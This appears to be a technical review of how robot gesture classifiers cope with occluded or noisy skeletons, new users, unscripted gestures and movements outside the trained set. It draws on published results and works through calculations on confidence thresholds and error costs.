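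The training loss combines the errors on both copies. The classifier has one branch for the body and one for the hands, and it produces three predictions: one from each branch and one from both together. Cross-entropy (CE) measures the error of a prediction as −log of the probability given to the correct gesture. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 1.20 when it is 30%. The loss for one copy is

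L_copy = CE(both) + 0.3 × [CE(body) + CE(hands)]

and the full loss is

L = L_intact + 0.5 × L_damaged + 0.5 × r × L_match

The last term is optional. It penalises differences between the predictions for the two copies:

L_match = τ² Σ p_intact log(p_intact / p_damaged)

The sum runs over the gestures and is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Dividing the classifier's scores by τ = 2 before the softmax makes both sets less extreme. Training treats the prediction for the intact copy as fixed, because otherwise the classifier could also reduce this term by worsening its predictions for intact copies. The weight r rises from 0 to 1 over the first 20 of the 80 passes through the data, since early predictions are unreliable.

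Fu and colleagues tested the result on 7,055 half-second windows from ten people. They trained on nine people, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each person (leave-one-subject-out). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Intact | Both hands masked | One arm and its hand masked | Hands masked for some frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.6 | 31.8 | 28.3 | 90.5 |
| Damaged copies | 95.7 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 92.6 |
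| Damaged copies and matching term | 95.9 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 92.7 |

Accuracy on intact skeletons varied between people with a standard deviation of about three points, so the loss of less than one point may be due to chance. The figures for masked joints vary by 0.3 points or less, but only because the random masking was repeated on the same recordings. This doesn't show how much the results would change with ten other people.

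The recovery shows that skeletons with a masked arm still contained enough information for about 80% accuracy, but the standard classifier reached only 28.3%. The random coordinates therefore caused most of its loss in accuracy, and missing information caused the rest. The 84.9% accuracy with both hands masked depends on the gesture vocabulary. Arm positions are enough to separate most of these seven gestures, but they would help little in telling a thumbs-up from a fist.

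These accuracies don't directly show how the robot would behave, because it does nothing when its confidence is below the threshold. Fu and colleagues don't report confidence scores for the masked skeletons, so it is unclear how often the robot would ignore a half-hidden "stop" gesture and how often it would make the more dangerous error of mistaking that gesture for "come".

### When a confidence score makes things worse

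Giving the classifier a confidence value for each joint might let it disregard the bad ones. Fu and colleagues tested this with a simpler version of their classifier on NTU RGB+D 60, a public dataset of 60 everyday actions. None of the people in the test data appeared in the training data.

| Training | Confidence included | Intact | Hands masked | Arm masked | 20% of joints masked | 60% of joints masked |
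|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 94.3 | 79.5 | 49.3 | 19.6 | 2.9 |
| Standard | Yes | 94.4 | 81.8 | 27.9 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| Damaged copies | No | 94.3 | 88.1 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 49.1 |
| Damaged copies | Yes | 94.5 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 48.2 |
| Damaged copies and matching term | No | 94.4 | 88.2 | 83.5 | 91.6 | 55.5 |
| Damaged copies and matching term | Yes | 94.5 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 92.0 | 61.7 |

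With standard training, including the confidence lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 27.9% when an arm was masked. Intact recordings rarely contain a whole arm with zero confidence, so the zeros were probably one more input the classifier had not learned to interpret. Training on damaged copies removed most of the harm. Even then, including the confidence clearly helped only in the most extreme case, with 60% of joints masked and the matching term in use. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

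Masking a random 20% of joints harmed the standard classifiers more than masking an arm and its hand, which make up roughly 40% of the joints in this skeleton. This fits the fact that a masked arm leaves the rest of the body intact, while scattered errors corrupt bones throughout the skeleton.

Every kind of masking in these tests also appears in the training data, so the results show only that a classifier can learn to cope with damage its designers anticipated. *Reliability-Aware Prototype Calibration for Frozen Pose-Flow Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), on spotting unusual behaviour in video, includes two failures that Fu and colleagues did not test. One gives the joints misleading confidence values. The other replaces 20% to 60% of the frames in a track with another person's skeleton, as can happen when two people cross paths. The second could be especially hard for a gesture classifier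 to detect, because the substitute skeleton is complete and plausible.

Joints also go missing when they fall outside the camera image, which *Partial Skeleton Visibility for Action Recognition* (2026) treats as a separate problem from occlusion. As a robot with a low camera approaches someone, a raised hand may leave the top of the image and stay out of view.

### Jittering joints

Joints can also be present but unsteady. In *Action Recognition in Real-World Ambient Assisted Living Environment*, Zakka, Dai and Manso (2025) tested RE-TCN, their recogniser for monitoring older people at home, on the same 60 actions with random shifts added to the joints. When each joint had a 10% chance of a shift, the accuracy of ST-GCN, an older and widely used network, fell from 80.7% to 7.0%. With shifts half as large, it was 19.5%. RE-TCN, whose training included jitter, stayed at about 89% in both tests.

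This comparison has the same limit as the masking tests, because RE-TCN was trained on the kind of noise used in the test. A smaller experiment by Zakka and colleagues, with ten actions, gives a hint about the effects of unanticipated damage.

| RE-TCN's training | Accuracy with jitter | Accuracy with occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| No altered skeletons | 88.4% | 82.5% |
| Rotated skeletons | 92.2% | 90.7% |
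| Rotated, jittered and occluded skeletons | 94.2% | 94.4% |

Rotation produced about two-thirds of the improvement in both columns, even though it involves neither jitter nor missing joints. Varied training may therefore help with some kinds of damage that it doesn't include. However, this is one small dataset, and the damage was mild enough that the unprepared network stayed above 80%.

Zakka and colleagues also ran RE-TCN live with objects partly blocking the camera, but they report no accuracy figure for that demonstration. They note that nobody has yet tried the system in a home or care facility.

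### Lost frames

Sometimes the whole skeleton disappears, such as when someone walks in front of the camera or the computer processes frames too slowly. In *SHARDeg*, Malzard, Mital and colleagues (2025) tested how much the pattern of the loss matters. They trained five recognisers on intact skeletons of 120 actions, then deleted frames from the test recordings at regular intervals, at random, or in one continuous block.

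DeGCN was the most accurate of the five on intact recordings, at 87.2%. With 90% of frames deleted, leaving an average of three per second, it scored 55% when the remaining frames were evenly spaced, 42% when they were random and 16% when the deleted frames formed a single block. Evenly spaced frames still outline the whole movement, while losing a block can remove the only part that distinguishes one action from another.

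Studies of lost frames have mostly deleted them at random, which gives a result between the other two and doesn't show the worst case. The worst case could be ordinary for the greeter robot, because a passer-by who blocks the view for half a second removes every frame in its 16-frame window.

Malzard and colleagues then filled the gaps by assuming that each missing joint moved in a straight line between its positions in the frames before and after the gap. This changed which recogniser performed best.

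| Frames deleted | DeGCN | LogSigRNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| 90%, at regular intervals | 55.7% | 62.4% |
| 90%, at random | 38.3% | 49.6% |
| 90%, in one block | 23.0% | 23.9% |

LogSigRNN was the least accurate of the five on intact recordings, but its summary of the joints' path depends little on the camera's sampling rate. The most accurate recogniser in the first row would be the wrong choice for a robot that often loses frames. The lead in the last row is too small to rely on, and DeGCN did better on block losses when Malzard and colleagues divided the data by camera arrangement instead of by person.

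Filling gaps with a straight line also causes a delay that doesn't show up in recorded data. The robot can't fill the gap until the person is visible again, which may be too late to obey "stop". A straight line would also erase a wave that began and ended inside the gap.

The benchmark covers only the loss of complete frames. Malzard and colleagues leave partly hidden bodies and jitter from pose estimators to future work.

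### How real failures differ

Tests on artificially corrupted skeleton data, like tests with simulated haze, can miss problems that occur in real use. Real pose estimators make errors that persist over time and depend on what the person is doing.

Shin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Everybody Tracking Every Body*, measured a body tracker's errors in about 181,000 frames from cameras worn by people fencing, playing tag or building with Lego. The average error was 17.1 degrees per joint, and about half of it was an offset that stayed constant over a 4.3-second window. Errors in successive frames had a correlation of 0.826, whereas Zakka and colleagues drew fresh noise for every frame they jittered.

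This matters because a classifier can partly average out errors that change from frame to frame. If the correlation between errors is ρ in successive frames, ρ² two frames apart and so on, the average error over n frames has variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], with k running from 1 to n − 1

Averaging 16 frames reduces the standard deviation of the error to 25% of its original value if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 67% if the correlation between consecutive frames is ρ = 0.826. A classifier that copes well with independent jitter could therefore still fail on real errors of the same size.

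Smoothing has the same weakness. Zeng et al. (2021) explain in *SmoothNet* that simple filters easily remove sudden jitter, but long-lasting errors are much harder to correct. Large errors tend to occur in rare or complex poses, so an unfamiliar gesture may cause the errors that are hardest to remove. When Fan applied a standard filter to two pose estimators, the share of frames in which a joint jumped a noticeable distance fell only from about 21% to 19%, although some of those jumps were real movements.

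Real errors are also not clearly marked, whereas every missing joint in the masking tests has a confidence of exactly 0. Shin and colleagues found only a moderate link between their tracker's confidence in a detection and the size of its error, with a rank correlation of −0.43 (−1 would mean that higher confidence always came with a smaller error). A classifier trained to discount joints with zero confidence may still rely on a misplaced wrist with a confidence of 0.8.

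The joints a pose estimator misses depend partly on the gesture. *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (O'Brien, Sant and colleagues, 2026) compared eight estimators on signing, where hands often cross each other or the face. In 15 test cases with such overlaps, Sapiens was correct every time and OpenPifPaf only once. Translations also tended to be worse with estimators that often lost the hands.

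The choice of pose estimator therefore matters a lot, but the reliable ones may be too slow for a robot. Sapiens processed 3.3 images a second on a data-centre graphics card. The test set-up may partly explain the slow speed, since MediaPipe, which is designed to be fast, was no faster in the same comparison.

Detectors can miss a hand because of its pose, such as when the palm blocks the camera's view of the fingers. This was the main cause of missed detections in *Vision-Based Hand Shadowing for Robotic Manipulation via Inverse Kinematics*, a 2026 paper on robot arms that copy a person's hand. MediaPipe found no hand in 37.2% of 347 frames, and a second detector found none in 32.3%. The frames came from a single recording from the person's own viewpoint, so the percentages may not apply to a camera on a robot.

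For the greeter robot, "phone call" and "scratch head" both bring a hand to the head, which makes a pose estimator more likely to lose the hand than it is during "stop". If missing hands are common in recordings of "phone call", a classifier can learn to treat a missing hand as a sign of that gesture. It would then misclassify a worker whose hand is behind a crate as making a phone call. Masking hands equally often in every gesture in training would weaken this false cue, but a test that masks them in the same way can't show whether the classifier has learned the cue.

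Damaging the image instead of the skeleton produces more realistic errors, because the pose estimator then makes its own mistakes. *PoseBridge* (2026), a paper on recognising actions without training examples, does this by covering random blocks of the video and running the whole process again. It reports only partial robustness and lists severe pose-estimation failures and persistent occlusion as unsolved problems. However, the position of the blocks doesn't depend on the gesture. Researchers could avoid this limitation by recording people who gesture behind real crates and shelves, with a second, unobstructed camera to establish where the joints actually were.

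## New people and new ways of performing a gesture

Even if a pose estimator found every joint correctly, the classifier would receive different data for each person. Tall people have longer arms, left-handers often use the other hand, and some disabilities limit how far an arm can move. People also wave at different speeds and with larger or smaller movements. Thick gloves hide the fingers, and a helmet or a loose coat changes the outline of the body. These differences are covariate shift, because the data change while the gesture keeps its meaning. When people choose the gesture themselves, the same movement can also mean different things.

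Engineers can correct some of these differences with a calculation. Dividing the joint positions by shoulder width removes much of the effect of body size. Adding a mirror image of every recording provides examples of each gesture made with the other hand, though this doesn't work for gestures that mean "left" or "right". No simple formula corrects for people's habits, so a classifier has to learn from examples how much they vary.

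### Seven people in 3,312 image pairs

FR-GESTURE, the rescue-robot dataset that Foteinos and colleagues recorded, contains 12 commands. Some are signals, such as a fist at head level for "freeze", and others are mimes, such as digging for "fetch a shovel". Seven people performed each command once at six or seven distances, in two indoor scenes and one outdoor scene, while two cameras recorded colour and depth. The total fits four people at seven distances and three people at six:

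(4 × 7 + 3 × 6) × 12 commands × 3 scenes × 2 cameras = 3,312 image pairs

Photographing the same people from more distances or with more cameras would add images, but no new arm lengths or ways of making a fist. If 8% of people are left-handed, a group of seven has about a 56% chance (0.92⁷) of including no left-hander, however many images each person contributes.

*AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) compares models that read brain signals. In its tests on sleep recordings, accuracy on new people rose steadily as the training data included more people, up to about 40, even though the total number of samples stayed the same. The number of people needed for gestures may be different.

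Foteinos and colleagues tested four image classifiers with a random split and with a held-out-person split, which used five people for training, one for choosing the best version of each model (validation), and one for the final test. Both splits had 2,304 image pairs for training and 504 for the final test, so the amount of training data can't explain the difference in scores. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of a gesture's detections that are correct) and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

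| Model | Random split | Held-out person | Gap in points | Validation person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.42 | 87.73 | 8.69 | 95.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 92.46 | 65.67 | 26.79 | 88.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.07 | 52.18 | 37.89 | 75.79 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90.87 | 39.68 | 51.19 | 57.93 |

The four models score within about six points of each other on the random split, and all look usable. The gap between the best and worst grows to 48 points on the new person, and the worst model gets most gestures wrong.

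The random split was probably even easier because the two cameras photographed the same gesture at the same moment. Foteinos and colleagues don't mention keeping these paired images together. If the pairs weren't kept together, about 70% of the test images had a counterpart in the training data showing the same person in the same pose from another angle.

The last column is a reason to treat the exact gaps with caution. The validation person was also absent from training, yet ResNet-18 scored 23 points higher on them than on the test person. Some of this difference is bias, because the team kept the version of each model that did best on the validation person. The rest suggests that a different test person could have produced a very different result. Foteinos and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet does best because it is small and less prone to memorising its training data. This is plausible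 but hard to confirm with one test person.

The test person also stood in the same three scenes as everyone else, so the scores don't measure how well the system handles a new person in a new place. All seven participants were white, five were men, and the people in the pictures were students in casual clothes at a university. Experienced first responders helped to refine the commands, but nobody in the images wears a first responder's gloves, helmet or mask. This gear could matter a lot for some commands. "OK to go" is two thumbs up at head height and "evacuate the area" is two thumbs down at the same height, so a bulky glove could make them hard to tell apart.

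### When people choose their own gestures

The participants in FR-GESTURE followed a script. Käs and colleagues describe an earlier study, hiROS, that gave 190 people goals to communicate to a robot without telling them how to gesture. The gestures differed greatly from person to person.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *A Proposed Set of Communicative Gestures for Human Robot Interaction*, first asked people questions such as how they would tell a robot to stop in place. They then showed the same people a video of a proposed gesture for each command and asked them to copy it. To measure how much the difference between people's own gestures and the copied ones matters to a classifier, they trained the same type of network on each set of recordings.

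| Videos per gesture | Accuracy on freely chosen gestures | Accuracy on copied gestures |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 17.1% | 81.0% |
| About 100 | 19.7% | 79.2% |
| About 150 | 21.2% | 82.3% |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Tan and colleagues conclude that people do not share a natural set of gestures for these commands, and what they saw in the videos supports this. The accuracy figures alone are weaker evidence, because the list of commands includes near-synonyms such as "stop" and "pause", or "agree" and "thumbs up". A classifier would confuse the two commands in such a pair even if everyone made the same gesture for both.

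Tripling the number of videos added only four points, which gives little support to Tan and colleagues' belief that a much larger dataset could bring freely chosen gestures up to a similar accuracy. The recordings also show people alone in front of a webcam, because the pandemic kept participants away from the robot. People might gesture differently at a machine moving towards them.

Laplaza, Oliver and colleagues (2022), in *Body Gesture Recognition to Control a Social Robot*, also let people vary how they performed each gesture. They gave ten volunteers a vague description of each gesture and let them use either arm or both. On people left out of training, the classifier recognised 27 of 30 "right" gestures but only 12 of 30 "stop" gestures, classifying 13 of the "stop" gestures as "yes". Differences between people only partly explain this confusion, because the two gestures also put the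 body in a similar pose and differ mainly in the hand, which the skeleton described poorly. The team also used the test data to decide when to end training, so the system might do worse with other people.

### Standard gestures or personal ones

Tan and colleagues recommend standard gestures, which need less training data. They designed 25 gestures based on sign language, military signals and diving signals, then removed five that the classifier often confused. Its accuracy on the remaining 20 was 84.1%. Käs and colleagues also designed their gestures around the limits of recognition. They avoided finger positions, which are hard to see from far away, and merged "no" with "stop" and "yes" with "continue". Merging "no" with "stop" removes the risk of confusing the two, but a robot that uses this set can't respond to them differently.

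The drawback is that users have to learn the gestures, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. This is reasonable for a fire brigade or a dive team, whose members already train with hand signals, but less so for hospital visitors. Training also can't help someone who is physically unable to make the movement. For example, "follow me" in the set that Käs and colleagues use requires both hands above the head.

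The alternative is for the robot to learn each user's own gestures. Laplaza and colleagues argue that gesture languages designed by people who are used to robots are unlikely to work for people who aren't. In their user study, 15 people with no robot experience rated natural gestures above a remote control for comfort and naturalness. However, a hidden operator interpreted the gestures, because the team worried that recognition errors would affect the ratings. The study therefore shows that people like natural gestures when the robot understands them, but it did not test the difficult task of getting a robot to do so.

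Personal gestures can conflict when several people use one robot. If a raised palm means "stop" for one worker and "come" for another, the robot must identify the person before it can interpret the gesture. Personal gestures are also a poor fit for safety commands, because a stranger may need to stop the robot without having registered a gesture. A robot could use a standard gesture for "stop" and let users choose their own for other commands.

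### Why standard gestures still need testing on new people

People perform the same gesture differently, even after instruction. In *mmEgoHand*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a head-worn radar and motion sensor for detecting hand gestures. Ten volunteers performed eight set gestures, such as a click, a swipe or a two-handed zoom, while sitting, lying and standing. The system was 90.8% accurate when the team trained it on 16 of the 20 repetitions of each gesture and tested it on the other four. The next table shows its accuracy under new conditions, before and after further training on one or two examples of each gesture from those conditions.

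| New condition | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new people | 63.1% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Each person and hand in turn | 62.0% | 69.4% | 74.7% |
| Sitting, in a new room | 54.4% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| Lying, in a new room | 51.4% | 70.3% | 77.0% |
| Standing, in a new room | 51.4% | 60.4% | 74.5% |
| Left hand, after training on the right | 28.3% | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| Right hand, after training on the left | 25.0% | 58.9% | 77.2% |

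The first row is the clearest test of new people, since none of the four appeared in training. The paper labels the second row "leave-one-person-out", but two left-handed volunteers each took part twice, once with each hand, so in four of the 12 rounds the training data included the test person using the other hand. One volunteer, who made smaller and more casual movements than the others, scored much lower.

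The other rows each combine several changes. Each posture had its own room, so the drop in score may come from the new posture or the new room. Most volunteers used only one hand, so a test on the other hand also involved new people. Even so, the results for a new hand are very poor. For comparison, two of the eight gestures use both hands, and a system that recognised only those two would score about 25%.

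Lv and colleagues recommend that new users perform each gesture at least twice before they start, which means 16 short movements for eight gestures. Two examples of each gesture improve accuracy greatly, but in every row it remains below the original 90.8%. The team didn't test whether the benefit lasts until another day, when the user may wear the device differently.

### A Wi-Fi test with almost no loss

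In some tests, accuracy is almost as high for new people as for familiar ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *WiFi-based Cross-Domain Gesture Recognition Using Attention Mechanism*, recognise gestures from the way a moving arm disturbs Wi-Fi signals. In a leave-one-subject-out test with 14 people, average accuracy was 98.92%, compared with 99.72% when the same people appeared in training and test. The lowest accuracy for any new person was 96.5%.

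Many conditions stayed the same in this test. Everyone performed the same six gestures, including a clap, a sweep and drawing a circle, with the same arrangement of one transmitter and six receivers. Someone had already marked where each gesture began and ended. Eight people performed the gestures in a classroom, two in a hall and four in an office, so whenever the team left one person out of the training data, it still included others from the same room.

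Liu and colleagues also trained on two rooms and tested on the third, and accuracy was still 97.61%, so the familiar room probably isn't the main reason for the high score. Each room seems to have had different participants, so this test changed the people as well. Accuracy fell more when people faced a direction absent from training, to 92.36% on average and to 83.52% for one direction in which the body blocked three of the six receivers.

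The contrast with mmEgoHand doesn't show that Wi-Fi handles new people better than radar. The Wi-Fi network trained on 13 people, compared with six for mmEgoHand. Its six receivers stayed still while the radar moved with the user's head, and it had fewer gestures to distinguish. Any of these could explain part of the difference. A moving sensor is the more realistic condition for a robot.

In earlier smartwatch research, loosening the strap reduced gesture-recognition accuracy more than switching to a new user did. Kunwar, Borar and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Deployable Gesture Recognition for Smartwatches*, cite work by Laput and Harrison in which accuracy fell from 95% to 88% for a new user and from 95% to 75% when users loosened the strap.

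To collect varied data, Kunwar and colleagues asked 24 people to gesture while sitting, standing and walking, with tight and loose straps, and sometimes to interpret the instructions in their own way. Their best network scored 98.2% on people left out of training, and 98.9% when those people wore a loose strap. Laput and Harrison's network reached 97.9% on new people after training on the same data, so the network design contributed little to the accuracy.

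The task was also much easier than the earlier one with 25 classes, because the watch only had to distinguish payment gestures from other movements. Still, robot researchers could copy the method with little effort by asking each participant to repeat a command with the other hand, in gloves, lazily and in a hurry. This would add variety within each person, although it can't fully replace testing more people.

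### Learning a user's gestures from a few examples

If a network recognised gestures regardless of who made them, it would need no examples from a new user. One approach is to penalise the network during training whenever its internal features reveal the person's identity. *Conservative Subject Invariant EMG-based Gesture Recognition* (2026), which studies gestures detected from electrical signals in the forearm muscles, explains that this is difficult because the signals that identify the person overlap with those that identify the gesture, so removing the first can damage the second.

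Collecting a few examples from the user is often simpler. In *Why Personalization Matters*, Carminati, Braglia and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 people making 53 kinds of movement while wearing an armband that measures muscle activity and motion, for use with robots that hand over objects. Adding a few samples from a new user markedly improved recognition.

Such examples may also reduce the number of other people needed for training. *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography* (2026) tested a network that recognizes gestures from muscle signals and adapts to each new user from three repetitions of each gesture. The network was more accurate than a simple classifier built for the same user, by 6.9 points after training on nine people, 8.3 points with 20 and 8.1 points with 39, so going from 20 to 39 people did not help. With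 fewer than about ten people, training could fail completely, and the network then gave the same answer for every gesture.

A robot can also recognise an added gesture without acting on it. Fu and colleagues added three gestures to their greeter robot by adapting the trained classifier. In live trials, the robot recognised 44 of 45 added gestures and 102 of 105 original ones, but it carried out the right behaviour for only 64% of the added gestures and about 86% of the originals. Low confidence causes most of the robot's missed responses, so reporting only recognition would leave out most of this difference.

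One-shot learning requires only one demonstration. Joshi and Sattar's diver system, which compares the shapes that a diver's joints trace, can add a gesture without further training. The diver starts the recording with a Vulcan salute (a gap between the middle and ring fingers), performs the gesture, and salutes again to end the recording. The system keeps only the joints that moved a lot and stores a simplified drawing of their path.

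When the diver gestures later, several measures of shape each vote for the closest stored drawing, and the gesture with the most votes wins. One of the simpler measures is circularity:

circularity = 4π × area / perimeter²

This value is 1 for a circle, about 0.79 for a square and about 0.60 for an equilateral triangle, whatever their size, so a long-armed diver and a short-armed one get the same value for the same shape. Speed doesn't affect the drawing either, so the system needs no adjustment for slow users, but it can't distinguish two commands that differ only in speed.

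The method still depends on whose demonstration it stores. The system tracks only the right wrist for seven of the eight gestures in the larger test. A diver who drew a circle with the left hand would therefore barely move that wrist, and would need to record a separate version of the gesture.

The 89% accuracy on those eight gestures comes from 400 trials on land, 50 for each gesture. Most of the errors were between similar shapes, such as a triangle and a V. Joshi and Sattar had not yet tested the system on board a robot under water or run a user study. They don't report how many people performed the gestures, or whether the same people had recorded the demonstrations. If they had, the result shows that the system can recognise a user's own gestures again, but not that one diver's demonstration works for another.

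## Gestures outside the trained set

Most of the tests described so far used gestures that the classifier was trained to recognize, even when the light was poor or an arm was missing. People near a robot also scratch their heads, carry boxes, talk with their hands and make signals that nobody taught the robot. A closed-set classifier labels each of these as one of the gestures it was trained on, sometimes with high confidence.

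### How a scratch of the head becomes a phone call

Take a classifier with three classes: "come", "stop" and "phone call". Someone scratches their head, which looks nothing like "come" or "stop" and a little like a phone call. Suppose the classifier gives the three classes scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

come: e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1.0 + e^3.0) = 1.65 / 24.45 ≈ 7%

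stop: 2.72 / 24.45 ≈ 11%

phone call: 20.09 / 24.45 ≈ 82%

With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the robot responds as if the person were on the phone.

The 82% means only that "phone call" fits better than the other two classes, not that it fits well. If none of the three fitted well and all their scores were 5 points lower, softmax would produce the same percentages, because the factor e^−5 cancels out.

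Confidence can rise as a movement becomes less like the training data. The network's score for each gesture is a weighted sum of the features it extracts, so an exaggerated movement that doubles every feature roughly doubles the scores. For example, doubling scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 to 1.0, 2.0 and 6.0 raises the confidence in "phone call", the highest-scoring gesture, from 82% to 98%.

Adding a "scratch head" class, as Fu and colleagues did, solves this particular problem. If the new class scores 5.0, its probability is 86% and that of "phone call" falls to 12%. But someone adjusting their glasses could still cause the same error.

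### Signals, ordinary movements and changed meanings

An unknown gesture is a deliberate signal that the robot wasn't trained to recognize, such as a salute to the first version of the greeter robot. The person expects a response, so the robot should ideally show that it didn't recognize the gesture.

A robot should ignore ordinary movements that aren't meant for it. Designers can collect examples of these movements and train the classifier to put them in a separate class. NUGGET, the dataset that Käs and colleagues recorded for warehouse robots, has 14 gestures and a class called "Other" for everything else people do. FR-GESTURE, the rescue-robot dataset, has no such class. A classifier trained only on its 12 commands has to label a firefighter adjusting a helmet as one of them, and only a low confidence score can stop the robot from acting.

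The classifier can also identify a movement correctly while the person means something else by it. NUGGET and FR-GESTURE give conflicting meanings to several movements.

| Movement | Meaning in NUGGET | Meaning in FR-GESTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands raised | "Follow me" | "I need help" (the robot alerts the command centre) |
| Arms or hands crossed at the chest | "No" or "stop" | "Emergency situation" |
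| Hands crossed above the head | "Terminate" (the robot stops tracking the person) | "Operation finished" (the robot returns to its station) |

If a robot trained on NUGGET were used by a fire crew, and a firefighter raised both hands to request help putting out a fire, the robot would follow the firefighter and the command centre would never receive the request. A confidence threshold can't prevent this, because the classifier identifies the movement correctly and with high confidence, but the robot acts on the wrong meaning.

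If everyone at a site uses the same signals, an engineer can fix the problem simply by changing the action linked to each movement, without retraining the classifier. The fix is harder when crews with different signals work together, because the robot must identify the person first or ask for confirmation before it acts, as with personal gestures.

### A threshold for acting and a score for learning

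Besides the threshold of 0.7 for acting, Fu and colleagues use an uncertainty score u to decide which clips to save so that the classifier can learn from them later:

u = 0.5 × H(p)/log K + 0.3 × D + 0.2 × (1 − c̄)

H(p) is the entropy of the K gesture probabilities, −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one gesture has a probability of 100% and log K when all gestures are equally likely. D measures how much the predictions from the body and the hands disagree, from 0 for full agreement to almost 1. c̄ is the average confidence of the joints. The robot saves any clip with a score above 0.3.

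In the head-scratching example, the entropy term contributes 0.27. If the joints are clearly visible (c̄ = 0.9) and the two predictions agree, the total uncertainty score is 0.29. The robot then acts on the wrong gesture and doesn't save the clip, so nobody can use it to correct the classifier. If the disagreement were D = 0.3, the score would rise to 0.38 and the robot would save the clip, but it would still act on the wrong gesture because the score doesn't affect how it acts on gestures.

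### What the threshold cost in a live trial

In a live trial of the greeter robot's ten-gesture version, five new people made 150 prompted gestures. The system recognised 146 of them correctly, but the robot produced the right behaviour in only 119 trials (79.3%). Fu and colleagues report that 98.3% of the robot's actions were correct, so it must have acted in about 121 trials, doing the wrong thing in two, and done nothing in the other 29.

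The classifier misidentified four gestures, so it had recognised the gesture correctly in at least 25 of those 29 trials. If the robot had always acted on the most likely gesture, it would have responded correctly about 146 times and wrongly about four. The threshold therefore prevented about two wrong actions and blocked about 27 correct ones.

These counts are somewhat uncertain, partly because the right response to "phone call" and "occupied" is to wait, and Fu and colleagues don't explain how they distinguished deliberate waiting from a failure to act. Two wrong actions in 121 are also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The robot didn't approach after any of the 15 "stop" gestures, but even if it approached after 18% of such gestures in the long run, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no approaches in a sample that small.

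Whether the threshold is worth its cost depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let W be the cost of a wrong action and M the cost of a missed command, and suppose that the confidence p is the true probability that the classifier is right. On average, acting costs (1 − p)W and doing nothing costs pM, so the robot should act when

p > W / (W + M)

Fu and colleagues use a confidence threshold of 0.7 for every gesture. That makes sense if a wrong action is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed command, which may be true for "come" but not for "stop". If ignoring a "stop" gesture is nine times as bad as halting unnecessarily, the robot should halt whenever its confidence that the gesture means "stop" is above 0.1.

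A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the vocabulary grows, so the robot may respond to fewer gestures even if it is no less accurate. If the other gestures all have equal scores, the leading gesture must score 2.6 points higher than them to reach a threshold of 0.7 with seven gestures, and 3.0 points higher with ten.

### Why prompted gestures don't measure false activations

In the live trial, every input was a gesture that the classifier had learned, so there was very little for the threshold to reject. The threshold would help most in daily use, when most movements aren't commands, but a trial of prompted gestures can't measure that benefit. Prompted trials can reveal some unwanted actions if researchers count them. *OpenZilo* (2026), which describes a smart ring for controlling robots, reports eight unintended physical actions and nine correctly recognised gestures that didn't complete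 the task. These counts can't show how often the robot would move while the wearer was cooking or typing.

Hand movements that don't depict a particular word appear to be common when people talk. For *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild*, Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman (2026) collected 139,503 clips from lectures, talk shows and interviews. Annotators marked whether the speaker's hands depicted a particular word, such as by tracing a circle while saying "circle". Only about one clip in eight contained such a gesture, even though the team had selected words that people often gesture and clips with visible, moving hands.

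In a test where half of the clips contained a meaningful gesture, their best classifier found 69.0% of those gestures, and 79.9% of its detections were correct. It therefore mistook about 17% of the other clips for meaningful gestures. At these rates, 36% of its detections would be correct if only one clip in eight contained a meaningful gesture, as in the full dataset. The figure could differ for a robot, since people move differently near a robot than when talking to an audience.

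With a stricter confidence threshold, more of a classifier's detections are correct, but it misses more gestures. When Hegde and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, 93.2% were correct, but the classifier found only 35% of the gestures. This version used ten seconds of video to judge a four-second clip. With only the four seconds, 87.3% of detections were correct. The longer video shows how a person normally moves, which makes a deliberate gesture easier to pick out. The greeter robot's classifier uses about half a second of video.

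*VergeIO* (2025) directly measured how often glasses that respond to eye movements activate by mistake during everyday activities. The system wrongly detected a gesture in 2.43% of time windows while people ate, 1.45% while they walked and talked, and 0.50% while they read. When users first had to raise their eyebrows to activate the system, the rate was no higher than 0.015% in any activity.

Even a small error rate can produce frequent false detections. A robot that classifies a new window every eight frames, at 30 frames a second, makes 13,500 decisions an hour. An error rate of 0.50% would mean about 68 false detections an hour, and 0.015% would mean about two. A filter that requires several identical outputs in a row would reduce both numbers. For a buyer, false activations per hour would be a more useful figure than accuracy on prompted gestures.

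Robots could use an activation gesture too. NUGGET already includes one for "attention", a single raised hand. "Stop" should work without it, since a person in danger may have no time for two gestures.

### Training a classifier to reject

Open-set recognition means identifying known classes while rejecting everything else. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a method that compares the network's internal activity with the patterns typical of known classes, and uses the distance between them to estimate how likely the input is to be unknown. Unlike softmax, this method measures how well the input fits the best-matching class.

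*Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), on identifying people by their veins, uses a simple method for rejecting unknown inputs that would also work for gestures. The system stores a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class. It compares each new input with every prototype and rejects the input if the highest similarity is below a threshold τ. For example, a head scratch might have a similarity of 0.2 to "come", 0.3 to "stop" and 0.6 to "phone call". With τ = 0.8, the robot would do nothing, because even the closest match, "phone call", is below the threshold.

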